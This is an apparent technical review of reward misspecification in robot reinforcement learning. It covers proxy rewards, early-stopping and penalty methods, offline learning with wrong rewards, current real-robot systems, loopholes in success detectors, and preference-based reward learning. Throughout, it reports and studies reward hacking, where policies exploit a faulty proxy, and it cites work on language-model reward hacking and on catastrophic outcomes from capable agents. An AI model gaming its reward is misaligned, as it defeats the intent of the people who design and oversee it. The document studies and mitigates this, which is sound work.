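At first the arm has time to spare, and the fastest way to increase the proxy is to open both drawers more often. This continues until it opens each drawer ten times, which uses up the five minutes. The policy has now reached a face of the solid, where the only way to raise the proxy is to replace each opening of the middle drawer with two of the upper one. If training continues to the end, the arm opens the upper drawer 30 times and never opens the middle one.

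| Stage of training | Middle drawer | Upper drawer | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Time runs out | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Proxy maximised | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The reward did not change during training. In the interior, following any proxy at an angle of less than 90° to the true reward initially increases both rewards. At a face, the policy can follow only the part of the proxy's direction that runs along the face, and this part may point away from the true reward. A smaller angle between the two rewards makes this less likely.

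To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small grids, trees and random environments with up to a few hundred states. They combined randomly drawn rewards to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. As they made the policy favour high-scoring actions over random ones more strongly, true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't predict how often a hand-written robot reward will fail. Strengthening the preference for high-scoring actions is a reasonable stand-in for training on more trials, but a real learning algorithm may take a less direct path.

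### When to stop

The geometry suggests a rule for stopping before the drop. After each stretch of training, the designer divides the gain in proxy return by the distance that the occupancy measure has moved. Training should stop when

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin(θ) · ‖R̃‖

Here θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, and ‖R̃‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing any part that cannot affect the ranking of policies. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping at this point avoids a drop in true return for every true reward within that angle of the proxy. If the gains per unit of distance shrink as training proceeds, stopping there also gives the best worst-case return of any point on the training path.

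In the drawer example, the proxy is the vector (1, 1), with length √2, and the true reward is (1, 0). The angle between them is 45°, so the threshold is 1. While both counts are rising, the proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance, so training continues. Once the arm starts opening upper drawers at the expense of middle ones, the gain falls to 0.45, which is below the threshold, and the rule stops training with ten openings of each drawer.

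The rule only works if θ is large enough. A designer who believed the angle was at most 15° would set a threshold of 0.37, and training would continue until the arm ignored the middle drawer. But if the owner had been happy with either drawer, the proxy would have been correct, and stopping at 20 openings instead of 30 would have lost a third of the possible return.

In the experiments, early stopping prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Karwowski and colleagues could calculate the angle because they had generated both rewards themselves. A robotics laboratory would have to estimate it, for example from expert judgements of the robot's behaviour. It would also have to estimate the occupancy measure from rollouts, which Karwowski and colleagues warn may be expensive and noisy. The rule therefore needs more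 real-robot data, which is already scarce.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to extremely capable agents. They give conditions under which maximising a fixed, misspecified objective provably leads to worse outcomes than acting with no information. A superintelligent humanoid robot could do enormous damage in pursuit of an arbitrary reward, while one with an untrained network would only fall over. Under the same conditions, limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable outcomes. This is a theoretical result about agents far beyond current robots, but the relationship between capability and outcome has the same shape as the curve in the drawer example.

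### Staying close to a known policy

Instead of stopping early, a designer can penalise the policy for moving too far from one whose behaviour is already acceptable. *Correlated Proxies* analyses this approach. It assumes the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions of a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. It counts a policy trained on the proxy as reward hacking if that policy earns less true return than the base policy.

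The main theorem gives a guaranteed minimum for the improvement in true return. With improvements measured in standard deviations of the per-step rewards under the base policy, and returns rescaled to a per-step average, it states that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy return improves by one standard deviation. If the new policy's state-action pairs are on average twice as frequent as they were under the base policy, χ² is 1 and the guaranteed minimum improvement is 0.5. If they are five times as frequent, χ² is 4 and the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.25, so the bound no longer rules out hacking.

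*Correlated Proxies* tested this penalty on three of the environments that Pan and colleagues used. In the insulin simulator, the proxy now emphasised the cost of insulin, and the true reward measured the patient's health. The table gives median true returns, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher (less negative) is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
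|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy without the penalty produced policies much worse than the base policy. Adding the penalty made them better than the base policy, although only slightly in the epidemic task. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true return, which a designer could not have identified without access to the true reward.

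Penalising differences in individual actions worked less well. In the insulin simulator, each slightly smaller dose looks harmless, but over many steps these doses push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty therefore has to depend on which states the policy reaches. Even weak optimisation of a faulty reward can have effects that accumulate. Luo and colleagues found that optimising a visual reward more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

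Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gave better worst-case returns than the earlier method. They note that a correlation measured on the base policy does not constrain the reward in states that policy never visits. They attribute some of the earlier method's visits to such states to a poorly trained network that estimated how far the policy had moved from the base policy. By their analysis, the error in this estimate shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it can take 16 times as much data, which is much harder to collect on a robot arm than in a simulator.

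### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The learners in the experiments so far try new behaviour during training. *Offline reinforcement learning* instead trains a policy only on a fixed set of recordings, and a wrong reward can then do surprisingly little harm.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard simulated datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. One task was to make a hopping robot move forward quickly without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did better than the policies that had produced the data, and in some cases better than policies trained on the true reward.

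*Pessimism* is part of the explanation. An offline learner can't observe the result of an action missing from its data, so many algorithms assign low values to unfamiliar actions. One common method subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the estimated value of an action that appears n times in the data. An action recorded four times gets five times the penalty of one recorded 100 times. The resulting policy tends to stay in situations the data covers and to avoid actions that would later lead out of them.

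The rest of the explanation is that people usually record attempts to do a task, and stop recording when something goes badly wrong. A policy that stays within such data will often do the task reasonably well. Li and colleagues call this *positive data bias*.

One experiment illustrates this with a small grid containing a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. Recordings end early if the agent touches the lava, but the agent can stay at the key forever. A pessimistic algorithm gives the lowest value to whatever follows the end of a short recording, so the safest plan is to go to the key and stay there. The agent learned the same successful policy from all three wrong rewards, even though the negated reward penalised it for touching the key. A policy that only imitated the recordings failed because some of the recorded actions led to the lava.

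A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the constrained problem of maximising the proxy return without leaving the recorded states and actions. The informal version of their theorem requires the recordings to cover everything the optimal policy does. It also requires positive bias, meaning that any policy that nearly solves the constrained problem is also nearly optimal under the true reward. The learned policy then has low regret and is unlikely to leave the data, and both bounds shrink towards zero with more pessimism and more data. The result depends heavily on the bias condition, because when every policy that satisfies the constraint is good, the reward has little effect on how good the learned policy is.

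A later result fits this account. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reversed some or all of the patient preference labels used to train an offline insulin controller. Performance deteriorated significantly only when all the labels were wrong. The paper suggests that pessimism may explain this robustness.

### Why more varied recordings can hurt

The protection disappears if the data contain many different ways to keep going. Li and colleagues found this with recordings of a simulated running robot. Every run lasted 1,000 steps regardless of quality, so staying within the data no longer favoured good runs over bad ones. In most cases, the wrong rewards did no better than imitation. On one dataset that mixed mediocre and expert runs, performance got worse as the reward moved further from the true one. Wrong rewards also did worse on hopping and walking data from many different policies.

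If every recording shows a person opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, a pessimistic policy will almost certainly open it too, even with a reward of zero. If an equal number of recordings show someone opening the upper drawer, both behaviours are familiar, and the reward determines which one the policy learns. A proxy that counts any open drawer as success will favour whichever opens faster. The wider dataset allows the robot to learn more tasks, but it also makes it possible for a faulty reward to select the wrong one.

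Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing a dataset by training on it with deliberately wrong rewards. If the policy still performs well, good results with the intended reward may be due more to the dataset than to the reward. On 15 simulated robot manipulation tasks, two of the more pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat imitation even with wrong rewards. But imitation often beat offline learning with the true reward, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that a reward is well designed.

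Data bias can also lead a pessimistic policy to reproduce the wrong behaviour, even with a correct reward, if that is mostly what people have recorded.

### Fewer trials limit the damage and hide the fault

A small trial budget can protect a robot from a faulty reward. If training ends while the drawer-opening arm still opens each drawer ten times, the arm never learns to abandon the middle one. On this view, incomplete training works like early stopping, except that nobody has chosen the stopping point with the true reward in mind.

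But the same small budget makes the fault harder to detect, because a short test can easily miss a failure that is still rare. Longer training may make the failure common enough to catch, but by then the robot has learned the bad behaviour. The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues observed are even harder to detect in advance, because the bad behaviour may not occur at all before the change.

Early rollouts can also make a proxy look better than it is. Pan and colleagues found a lower correlation between proxy and true return among the later policies that scored highest on the proxy than among policies from the first 1% of training. The correlation often remained positive even where hacking occurred, so a good correlation on a few early trials is weak evidence that further training will be safe.

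They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they report did poorly on at least one task. On the epidemic task, one detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while another did so 88% of the time. A laboratory with a new robot would not know in advance which detector to use.

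Optimisation can be strong even when trials are few. An algorithm that can learn the intended task in about 20 minutes, like that of Dong and colleagues, could probably also learn an unintended one that earns the same reward. As sample efficiency improves, a small trial budget therefore gives less protection against a wrong reward, unless the designer gets better at finding faults at the same rate.

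Scarce human judgements can make the reward itself worse, so they do not offer the same protection. In experiments with language models, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that hacking was more apparent when the proxy reward had been trained on less data. A robot with few trials and a reward learned from few labels may therefore have a worse reward but less opportunity to exploit it. Which effect is larger depends on the task and the algorithm, and can change when the laboratory trains for longer or adds more varied recordings. A reward that caused no trouble in the first hour needs checking again after either change.

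## How few real trials does a robot need today, and what reward does it learn from?

By late 2026, a robot arm that already succeeds about half the time at a short manipulation task can learn to succeed almost every time with 10 to 35 minutes of practice. This requires a large pretrained policy, usually a few dozen demonstrations, and often a person ready to take over. The reward is nearly always sparse. A short program, an image classifier or a person judges whether the robot completed the task, and the reward contains no other information about what the designer wants.

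### From months to minutes

QT-Opt, a 2018 system that learned to grasp objects from camera images, needed months of robot time across a fleet, according to *Mulligan* (2026). In 2022, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine showed in *A Walk in the Park* that a four-legged robot could learn to walk in about 20 minutes. Its reward depended on forward speed, so the robot got feedback at every step.

By 2024, robots could learn manipulation tasks from minutes or hours of training on hardware. *SERL* (2024), a software package for such training, trained policies to insert a circuit board, route a cable and move objects in an average of 25 to 50 minutes each. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added human corrections and took on harder tasks, such as assembling a shelf. Its system, HIL-SERL, needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training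 for most tasks and six hours to learn to fit a timing belt over its pulleys. It reached 100% success on every task, while imitation learning from a similar amount of human data averaged about 50%.

These training times depend heavily on how much the starting scene varies. *Mulligan* notes that SERL reached its times with a narrow range of starting positions. When Dong and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on four tasks with a wider range, it averaged 5.5 successes in 30 trials. With more training, its successes on one of these tasks, picking up a cube, rose from 0 to 27.

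### How EXPO-FT learns

Dong and colleagues' EXPO-FT system succeeded in all 30 trials on each of eight tasks, after an average of 19.1 minutes of online data per task, with a range of 14 to 35 minutes. The tasks included flipping a toy egg with a spatula, potting a pool ball and putting a flower into a wine bottle.

EXPO-FT starts from π0.5, a pretrained VLA. From the camera images, the VLA proposes eight *action chunks*, which are short sequences of actions. A much smaller network, the *edit policy*, then makes a limited adjustment to each proposal. The original and edited chunks together give 16 candidates, and the robot uses the one with the highest Q-value, or estimated return. It executes four or eight actions from that chunk, or 0.4 to 0.8 seconds of motion, before the process repeats.

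The robot stores every executed chunk and its result in a *replay buffer*. Training draws on this buffer repeatedly, so a chunk from the first minute can still improve the policy in the nineteenth minute. Some other algorithms learn only from rollouts of the current policy and discard older ones. EXPO-FT also puts the demonstrations into the buffer, so the Q-function trains on successful examples from the beginning.

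For a chunk of k steps, the Q-function learns to predict

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state after the chunk and a′ is the best candidate there. Under a sparse reward, every r is zero until the robot succeeds. With γ = 0.99 and eight-step chunks, a chunk that ends in success has a target of about 0.93. Once the Q-function has learned this, the chunk before it gets a target of about 0.86, and so on back to the start. A ten-second rollout contains 100 steps but only about 13 chunks, so news of a success has far fewer stages to travel.

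The edit policy learns to make changes that raise the Q-value. The VLA still learns by imitation, not directly from the reward, but the actions it imitates now include those the Q-function selected. Dong and colleagues found that the system did not reach 30 out of 30 within the same budget when the VLA was frozen. Starting without pretrained VLA weights still led to 30 out of 30, but took longer.

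### What the 19 minutes leave out

The 19.1 minutes include only the robot's motion during reinforcement learning, not the VLA's pretraining or the 10 to 40 demonstrations that people recorded for each task. Dong and colleagues first trained the VLA on these demonstrations until it succeeded at least about 40% of the time. In the final comparison, this starting policy averaged 20.5 successes in 30 trials.

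The figure also leaves out resets. People reset the scene between episodes for the pool shot and for two of the three stages of hanging a string of lights. In other tasks they stepped in only when something went wrong, such as the egg landing outside the pan. Someone had to write and test a success detector for each task, and an operator had to watch the robot during training. The final tests took another 30 trials per task. A policy that fails one time in ten would still pass all 30 about 4% of the time.

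*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a run on another system in which five minutes of data on the hardest part of a task took about 40 minutes of total experiment time. The ratio will differ between laboratories, but supervisors have to plan for the total time.

### Where other systems spend their trials

RL Token leaves the VLA frozen and compresses its internal features into a short vector, from which a small policy learns to refine the VLA's proposed actions. The small policy trains only on the part of the task that needs the most precision, such as pushing in an Ethernet plug. A person decides when to hand control to the small policy and labels the result. Xu and colleagues collected 400 to 1,000 episodes per task, or 15 minutes to five hours of robot data. Success on the high-precision part of a screw-driving task rose from 20% to 65%.

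*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PARTS, a system that divides a long task into subtasks and trains only on the ones that often fail. If three subtasks succeed 90%, 50% and 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 22% of the time, and a reward for full completion gives no credit to the other 78% of rollouts. PARTS gives a separate reward for each difficult subtask. With 29 minutes of rollouts, success at moving a cable from one router to another rose from 50% to 95%. With 17 minutes, the share of LEGO bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%.

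The shortest training times come from a version of EXPO-FT for moving objects. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained it with at most ten minutes of online data per task. A large VLA can take so long to compute an action that the scene has changed by the time the robot moves. The real-time version therefore applies its edits just before execution, using the latest camera images. Without any human interventions, average success on four tasks rose from 12.5 to 29 out of 30.

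| System | Robot data per task | Demonstrations | Who or what judges success in training | Human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues | Mostly 1–2.5 hours | 20–30 | Image classifier | Yes |
| RL Token, Xu and colleagues | 15 minutes–5 hours | 1–10 hours | Person | Optional |
| EXPO-FT, Dong and colleagues | 14–35 minutes | 10–40 | Hand-written rule | Yes |
| Real-Time EXPO-FT, Dong and colleagues | Up to 10 minutes | Yes, number not stated | Hand-written rule | No |
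| PARTS, Su and colleagues (cable task) | 29 minutes | 100 | Program written by a coding agent | No |

The systems are hard to rank because the results depend on the test conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared EXPO-FT with RL Token on three tasks, with human corrections for both. EXPO-FT succeeded in all 90 trials and RL Token in 74. Su and colleagues compared them on the cable task without corrections. RL Token succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and EXPO-FT in only four, fewer than the starting policy's ten.

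Dong and colleagues had found that EXPO-FT could still reach 30 out of 30 without corrections, though more slowly, but they tested this on simpler, single-stage tasks. Su and colleagues suspect that updating the whole VLA from one reward at the end of a long task damaged its existing skills, such as unplugging the cable. Both groups had to use unofficial versions of RL Token, so its scores may understate what the original can do.

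Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, trains in larger rounds. For π∗0.6, Amin and colleagues first pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. In each later round, the robot collects a batch of attempts, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Actions that do sufficiently better than this network predicts get the label "Advantage: positive". The VLA trains on both good and bad actions with their labels attached, and the robot then runs it with the positive label. This training more than doubled successful completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks, and one policy made espresso for 13 hours straight.

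### What counts as a scoop of candy

Every system in the table uses a sparse reward for success. Luo and colleagues also gave HIL-SERL a small penalty for gripper actions in tasks that involve grasping, to discourage needless opening and closing.

The EXPO-FT rule for scooping candy has two parts. First, the scoop must rise above a set height with candy-coloured pixels visible in it. Then the candy count must fall while the scoop is near the target container. In the main text, the count must fall by a threshold amount, while in the appendix it must reach zero. Either way, candy that leaves the scoop is assumed to have landed in the container, so a robot that poured candy over the near edge could earn the same reward as one that poured it neatly. Dong and colleagues accept minor spillage as success, but the rule as described doesn't measure how much candy spilled.

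Other detectors rely on similar shortcuts. The rule for picking up a cube checks that the gripper is high enough and only partly closed, which suggests that it is holding something, but does not check that the object is a cube. For the flower, the gripper must be in the target region and no camera may see any stem below the mouth of the bottle. A stem hidden from both cameras could satisfy this without being in the bottle. The pool rule gives no reward if the cue touches the black ball directly, which closes an obvious loophole.

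Discounting makes faster successes count more. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a success four seconds away counts for about 0.67 and one eight seconds away for about 0.45. A policy that opens a drawer in four seconds but succeeds only 70% of the time therefore has a higher discounted return, about 0.47, than one that takes eight seconds and always succeeds. Episodes did get shorter as EXPO-FT trained, but it scored perfectly in testing, so there is no sign that it sacrificed reliability for speed.

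Amin and colleagues make the tradeoff between speed and reliability explicit in their reward, which is −1 for every step before the end, 0 for a final success and a large penalty for a final failure. If that penalty were 10,000, saving 100 steps (two seconds on their robot) would offset a one-percentage-point rise in the failure rate. The designer has to choose this exchange rate, and a poor choice is an example of misweighting.

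PARTS needs a separate definition of success for each subtask it trains. For grasping a LEGO brick, the arm must lift the brick at least 5 cm and hold it for at least one second. A person specifies these conditions, and a coding agent turns them into a program. But a subtask can look complete and still make the next one harder. For example, Su and colleagues describe a robot that picks up an earbud at an angle that makes it difficult to insert. They therefore count preparation of the earbud case as successful only if the lid is open and the robot is holding the case in a suitable orientation, because a reward that ignored orientation would also reward the robot for holding the case in ways that make the next subtask harder.

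People rather than detectors judged the final EXPO-FT trials, so the perfect scores are good evidence that the policies did the tasks and had not merely learned to satisfy the rules. The scores are weaker evidence about qualities outside the definition of success, such as how hard the robot pressed on the bottle.

### How much damage a 5% error rate does

The accuracy of over 95% that Dong and colleagues report for their detectors does not separate missed successes from rewarded failures. *Sensitivity* is the share of successes that the detector recognises, and *specificity* is the share of failures that it correctly rejects. If the robot succeeds with probability p, the share of positive rewards that are genuine is

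sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The table shows what happens in 1,000 rollouts if both sensitivity and specificity are 95%.

| Robot's success rate | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 40% | 380 | 30 | 93% |
| 80% | 760 | 10 | 99% |

The same detector's rewards are therefore much more reliable when the robot is already fairly good. At a 10% success rate, almost a third of the rewards go to failures. At 40%, roughly the level at which Dong and colleagues begin reinforcement learning, about 7% do. Demonstrations and pretraining save exploration time and also make the early rewards more reliable.

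If the error rates stayed fixed, false positives would slow learning without changing its goal. Ignoring discounting, a policy that succeeds with probability p would have an expected reward of 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.9p. This rises with p, so a policy that succeeds more often would still score higher.

But error rates depend on what the robot does. Suppose a success detector for opening the middle drawer works perfectly except that it always accepts the upper drawer. If one early failure in 20 opens the upper drawer, the detector has a specificity of 95%. If a later policy opens the upper drawer every time, every rollout fails but gets the full reward, and the specificity is zero. A policy that opens the middle drawer 90% of the time and otherwise opens nothing earns less reward on average. Training can make a rare failure common, so a specificity measured on the early policy's failures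 may not hold for later policies.

It also matters whether the 95% is measured per image or per rollout, because accuracy per image can greatly overstate accuracy per rollout. HIL-SERL's classifier also exceeded 95% accuracy, but it judged individual camera images. Luo and colleagues trained it on about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which took around five minutes to collect, and added more where it made mistakes. If a failed rollout contained 100 images and each had an independent 5% chance of being misclassified as a success, more than 99% of failed rollouts would contain at least one such error. Real errors are not independent, and most images from a failed rollout look nothing like success, so the true figure should be much lower.

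A common remedy is to require several positive readings in a row. For catching a moving block, Real-Time EXPO-FT requires the gripper to be high and closed for five consecutive steps. For balancing a ball on a plate, the ball must stay near the centre for ten consecutive frames. PARTS requires the arm to hold a brick for one second and counts only new camera images, so one old image can't be counted repeatedly. These checks remove brief errors, but they don't help when the detector accepts the wrong drawer, because that drawer stays open. They can also be easy to pass, since ten frames of balancing last only a third of a second at 30 frames a second.

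Some outcomes are too ambiguous for an automatic detector. An earbud resting on its case looks much like one that is properly seated, so Su and colleagues had a person check those labels. They also report that the published EXPO-FT code lets a person override the reward by pressing a key. Learned visual reward models could replace such task-specific checks, but they make errors too.

### What a correction adds

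When an operator takes over, the robot gets information that a success detector does not provide. Suppose the arm is reaching for the upper drawer and the operator steers it to the middle one. The correction shows the robot, at the moment of its mistake, which drawer the operator wants, even if the detector would have rewarded opening either. It can also show how to do the task, for example that the robot should pull gently.

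How much of this information the robot retains depends on the algorithm. In HIL-SERL, corrections go into the same buffer as the demonstrations, and half of every training batch comes from that buffer. The policy learns from them through the Q-function, so training favours a gentle pull over a rough one only if the gentle pull leads to more or earlier reward. In RL Token, the operator's action replaces the VLA's proposal in the stored data, and training moves the small policy towards it. EXPO-FT uses corrections both to train the Q-function and as examples for the VLA to imitate. Amin and colleagues label every correction as positive, whatever their value network predicts, which they say is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections.

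They also acknowledge that experts don't always do so. Taking over disrupts the robot's motion, the quality of corrections varies, and an operator can't easily improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and help with exploration.

In tests by Dong and colleagues, a method that only imitated operators' corrections averaged 22.1 successes in 30 trials, barely above the starting policy. On the pool shot it did worse than the starting policy, with 14 successes instead of 23. Learning from a reward can produce techniques that operators never demonstrated. In RL Token, the policy learned to press on an Ethernet plug and wiggle it into place, which made it faster than the human operators. A reward that does not depend on force allows such techniques, but it would also allow one that gradually damages the socket.

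Interventions can also distort the reward. If an operator rescues a failing rollout, the detector records a success that the robot would not have achieved alone. Luo and colleagues warn that repeated long interventions ending in success make the Q-function too optimistic, especially early in training, and can destabilize learning. They recommend making brief, specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore.

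### After the operator stops

In the EXPO-FT experiments, the intervention rate fell to zero as the robot improved. The earlier corrections remain in the replay buffer, and the VLA has already learned from them, but their share of the data shrinks. If an operator supplies 1,000 of the first 2,000 steps and none after that, human actions fall from half of the online data at step 2,000 to a tenth by step 10,000. HIL-SERL limits this dilution by drawing half of each batch from the buffer that holds demonstrations and corrections.

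The Q-function still learns from the detector. If the detector accepts either drawer and the upper one opens faster, discounting gives the upper drawer a higher value. The operator corrected each reach for the upper drawer while present, but once the operator leaves, such a reach can earn the full reward, and training will reinforce it.

EXPO-FT has a partial safeguard, since the edit policy can change each proposed action by only a limited amount. But the VLA imitates the edited actions, so its next proposals may already include part of the change, and the edit policy can then move them further until small edits add up to a large shift over many updates.

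Published results do not show how quickly a robot would return to a habit that the operator had corrected, because none of these experiments deliberately continued training with a faulty detector after the corrections stopped. The intervention rate can't answer this either, because it reflects only whether the operator was satisfied with the robot's behavior at the time, and the policy keeps changing as long as training runs.

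## How much can a few demonstrations, comparisons or corrections reveal about the intended reward?

A few human judgements can identify the intended reward if the robot starts from a short list of candidates and asks about behaviours that the candidates score differently. Ten error-free answers can, in principle, single out one reward among 1,024. But learned rewards have often needed hundreds or thousands of answers, partly because a neural network can represent far more than 1,024 rewards and people make mistakes. Many wrong rewards also agree with every judgement the person has given, and more judgements of the same kind may not rule them out.

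### Learning from "this one is better"

People who can't write down a reward can often say which of two rollouts they prefer. Most methods interpret the answers with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that someone whose reward gives rollouts A and B the returns G(A) and G(B) prefers A with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp(G(A)) / [exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))]

The probability that a person chooses the better rollout depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is 50% when the returns are equal, 88% when they differ by 2 and 98% when they differ by 4. The model therefore predicts mistakes mainly when the two rollouts are about equally good.

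To learn a neural-network reward, an algorithm adjusts the network until the answers people gave become as probable as possible. With a list of candidate rewards, it can instead use Bayes' rule to compute the *posterior*, which is the probability of each candidate given the answers:

P(R | answer) ∝ P(answer | R) × P(R)

Suppose a designer thinks it equally likely that a cabinet's owner wants only the middle drawer open and that any open drawer will do. Each drawer that counts adds 2 to the return. The owner compares a rollout that opens the middle drawer with one that opens the upper drawer, and prefers the middle. The owner would give this answer with a probability of 88% if only the middle drawer counts and 50% if any drawer does. The posterior probability that only the middle drawer counts is therefore 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50), or 64%. Five such answers in a row would raise it to 94%.

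### Choosing what to ask

Some comparisons would have settled the matter sooner. The expected information in a comparison, measured in bits, is

H(answer) − average of H(answer | R) over the candidate rewards

Here H is the *entropy* of a yes-or-no answer, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. A comparison is most informative when the robot can't predict the person's answer but the person can answer with confidence.

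| Comparison | Chance of preferring the middle drawer if only it counts | Chance if any drawer counts | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer or nothing | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |
| Middle drawer or upper drawer | 88% | 50% | 0.13 bits |
| Middle drawer or two other drawers | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |

A robot that asks its owner whether an open middle drawer is better than a closed cabinet learns nothing about which drawers count, however often the owner answers, because the candidate rewards predict the same answer. If it asks the owner to compare an open middle drawer with two other open drawers, the candidates predict opposite answers, and two consistent replies are enough to raise its confidence in one of them to 98%.

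Sadigh and colleagues applied this kind of active questioning to robot reward learning in 2017. Their method, volume removal, chooses questions expected to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that volume removal sometimes produces uninformative questions and ignores how hard they are to answer. Choosing questions by expected information takes both problems into account.

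Many early methods assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) uses a more flexible statistical model. Computing the best question after every answer keeps people waiting, so *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik and Anari, 2024) describes a way to select several questions at once.

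On hardware, each new pair of rollouts also takes robot time. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) avoids this by searching existing recordings for the most informative pair. But the comparisons can then cover only recorded behaviour. If the middle drawer is the only one ever open in the recordings, no comparison can distinguish between the two candidates in the table.

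### Counting the answers

Telling apart 1,024 equally likely rewards takes 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. An error-free answer to a two-way comparison gives at most 1 bit, enough to rule out half of the remaining candidates, so the robot needs at least 10 answers. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, noise removes 0.47 bits (the binary entropy H(0.1)), leaving at most 0.53 bits per answer. The minimum rises to 10/0.53, or about 19 answers.

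These figures assume that every question splits the remaining candidates evenly. If a question separates a tenth of them from the rest, even an error-free answer provides 0.47 bits on average, so ten bits would take at least 22 such answers.

However, the robot may not need all 10 bits. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, so they choose questions that distinguish only between behaviours. If the 1,024 rewards fell into 32 equally likely groups, each with its own best behaviour, finding the right group would take 5 error-free answers or about 10 noisy ones.

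A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because the person chooses among more options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses a framework that treats a comparison as a choice between two rollouts, a correction as a choice among possible corrections, and a demonstration as a choice among all the rollouts the person could have shown. If there were 1,024 such rollouts, one demonstration could carry up to 10 bits. It would reach that maximum only if each candidate reward led the person to a different demonstration.

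Learning a neural-network reward takes far more data than these minimums. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that PEBBLE, a widely used method for learning from comparisons, needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer in simulation. At ten seconds each, these would take a person about 69 hours. Researchers usually have a program make the comparisons instead, using a reward they already know.

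Choosing questions carefully doesn't close this gap. Hejna and Sadigh selected comparisons for which several copies of the reward model predicted different answers. This helped noticeably with opening a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks. When real people answered, many of the selected pairs looked identical to them, for instance because the arm's joints were in only slightly different positions. People can only guess at such pairs, and a guess doesn't reveal what they prefer. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions and included more comparisons chosen at random.

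### Starting from other tasks or from a rough reward

Pretraining the reward model can also reduce the number of answers needed. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained a reward model on ten earlier manipulation tasks, using comparisons generated from known rewards. They searched for starting parameters that a few training steps on a small set of comparisons would turn into a good reward for a new task. During learning, the algorithm reset the model to these parameters after every batch of answers and refitted it to all the answers so far.

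On six new simulated tasks, the method matched PEBBLE's usual performance with a twentieth of the comparisons. That can still mean 1,250 comparisons instead of 25,000, but some easier tasks needed few enough for real people to answer. Using human answers, the method taught a simulated arm to close a window, which PEBBLE could not do at all with the same amount of feedback. People also found the method's questions easier to answer, probably because the pretrained reward sent the arm towards objects early on, so the rollouts differed visibly.

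Pretraining can also mislead the robot. PEBBLE made more progress than Hejna and Sadigh's method on closing a door, which the arm can do by slamming into it. Their pretrained reward favoured grasping the handle first, a habit from earlier tasks, and they suggest that pretraining constrained the learned reward too much. The owner might well want the robot to use the handle, but nobody had told it to.

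They also tested simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm. The arm had to reach a target point or push a block to one, and only the learned reward indicated where the target was. In both reaching tests, the arm ended an average of 6 cm from the target, compared with 11 and 13 cm for PEBBLE. In the pushing tests, the block ended 19 and 6 cm away, compared with 28 and 17 cm for PEBBLE.

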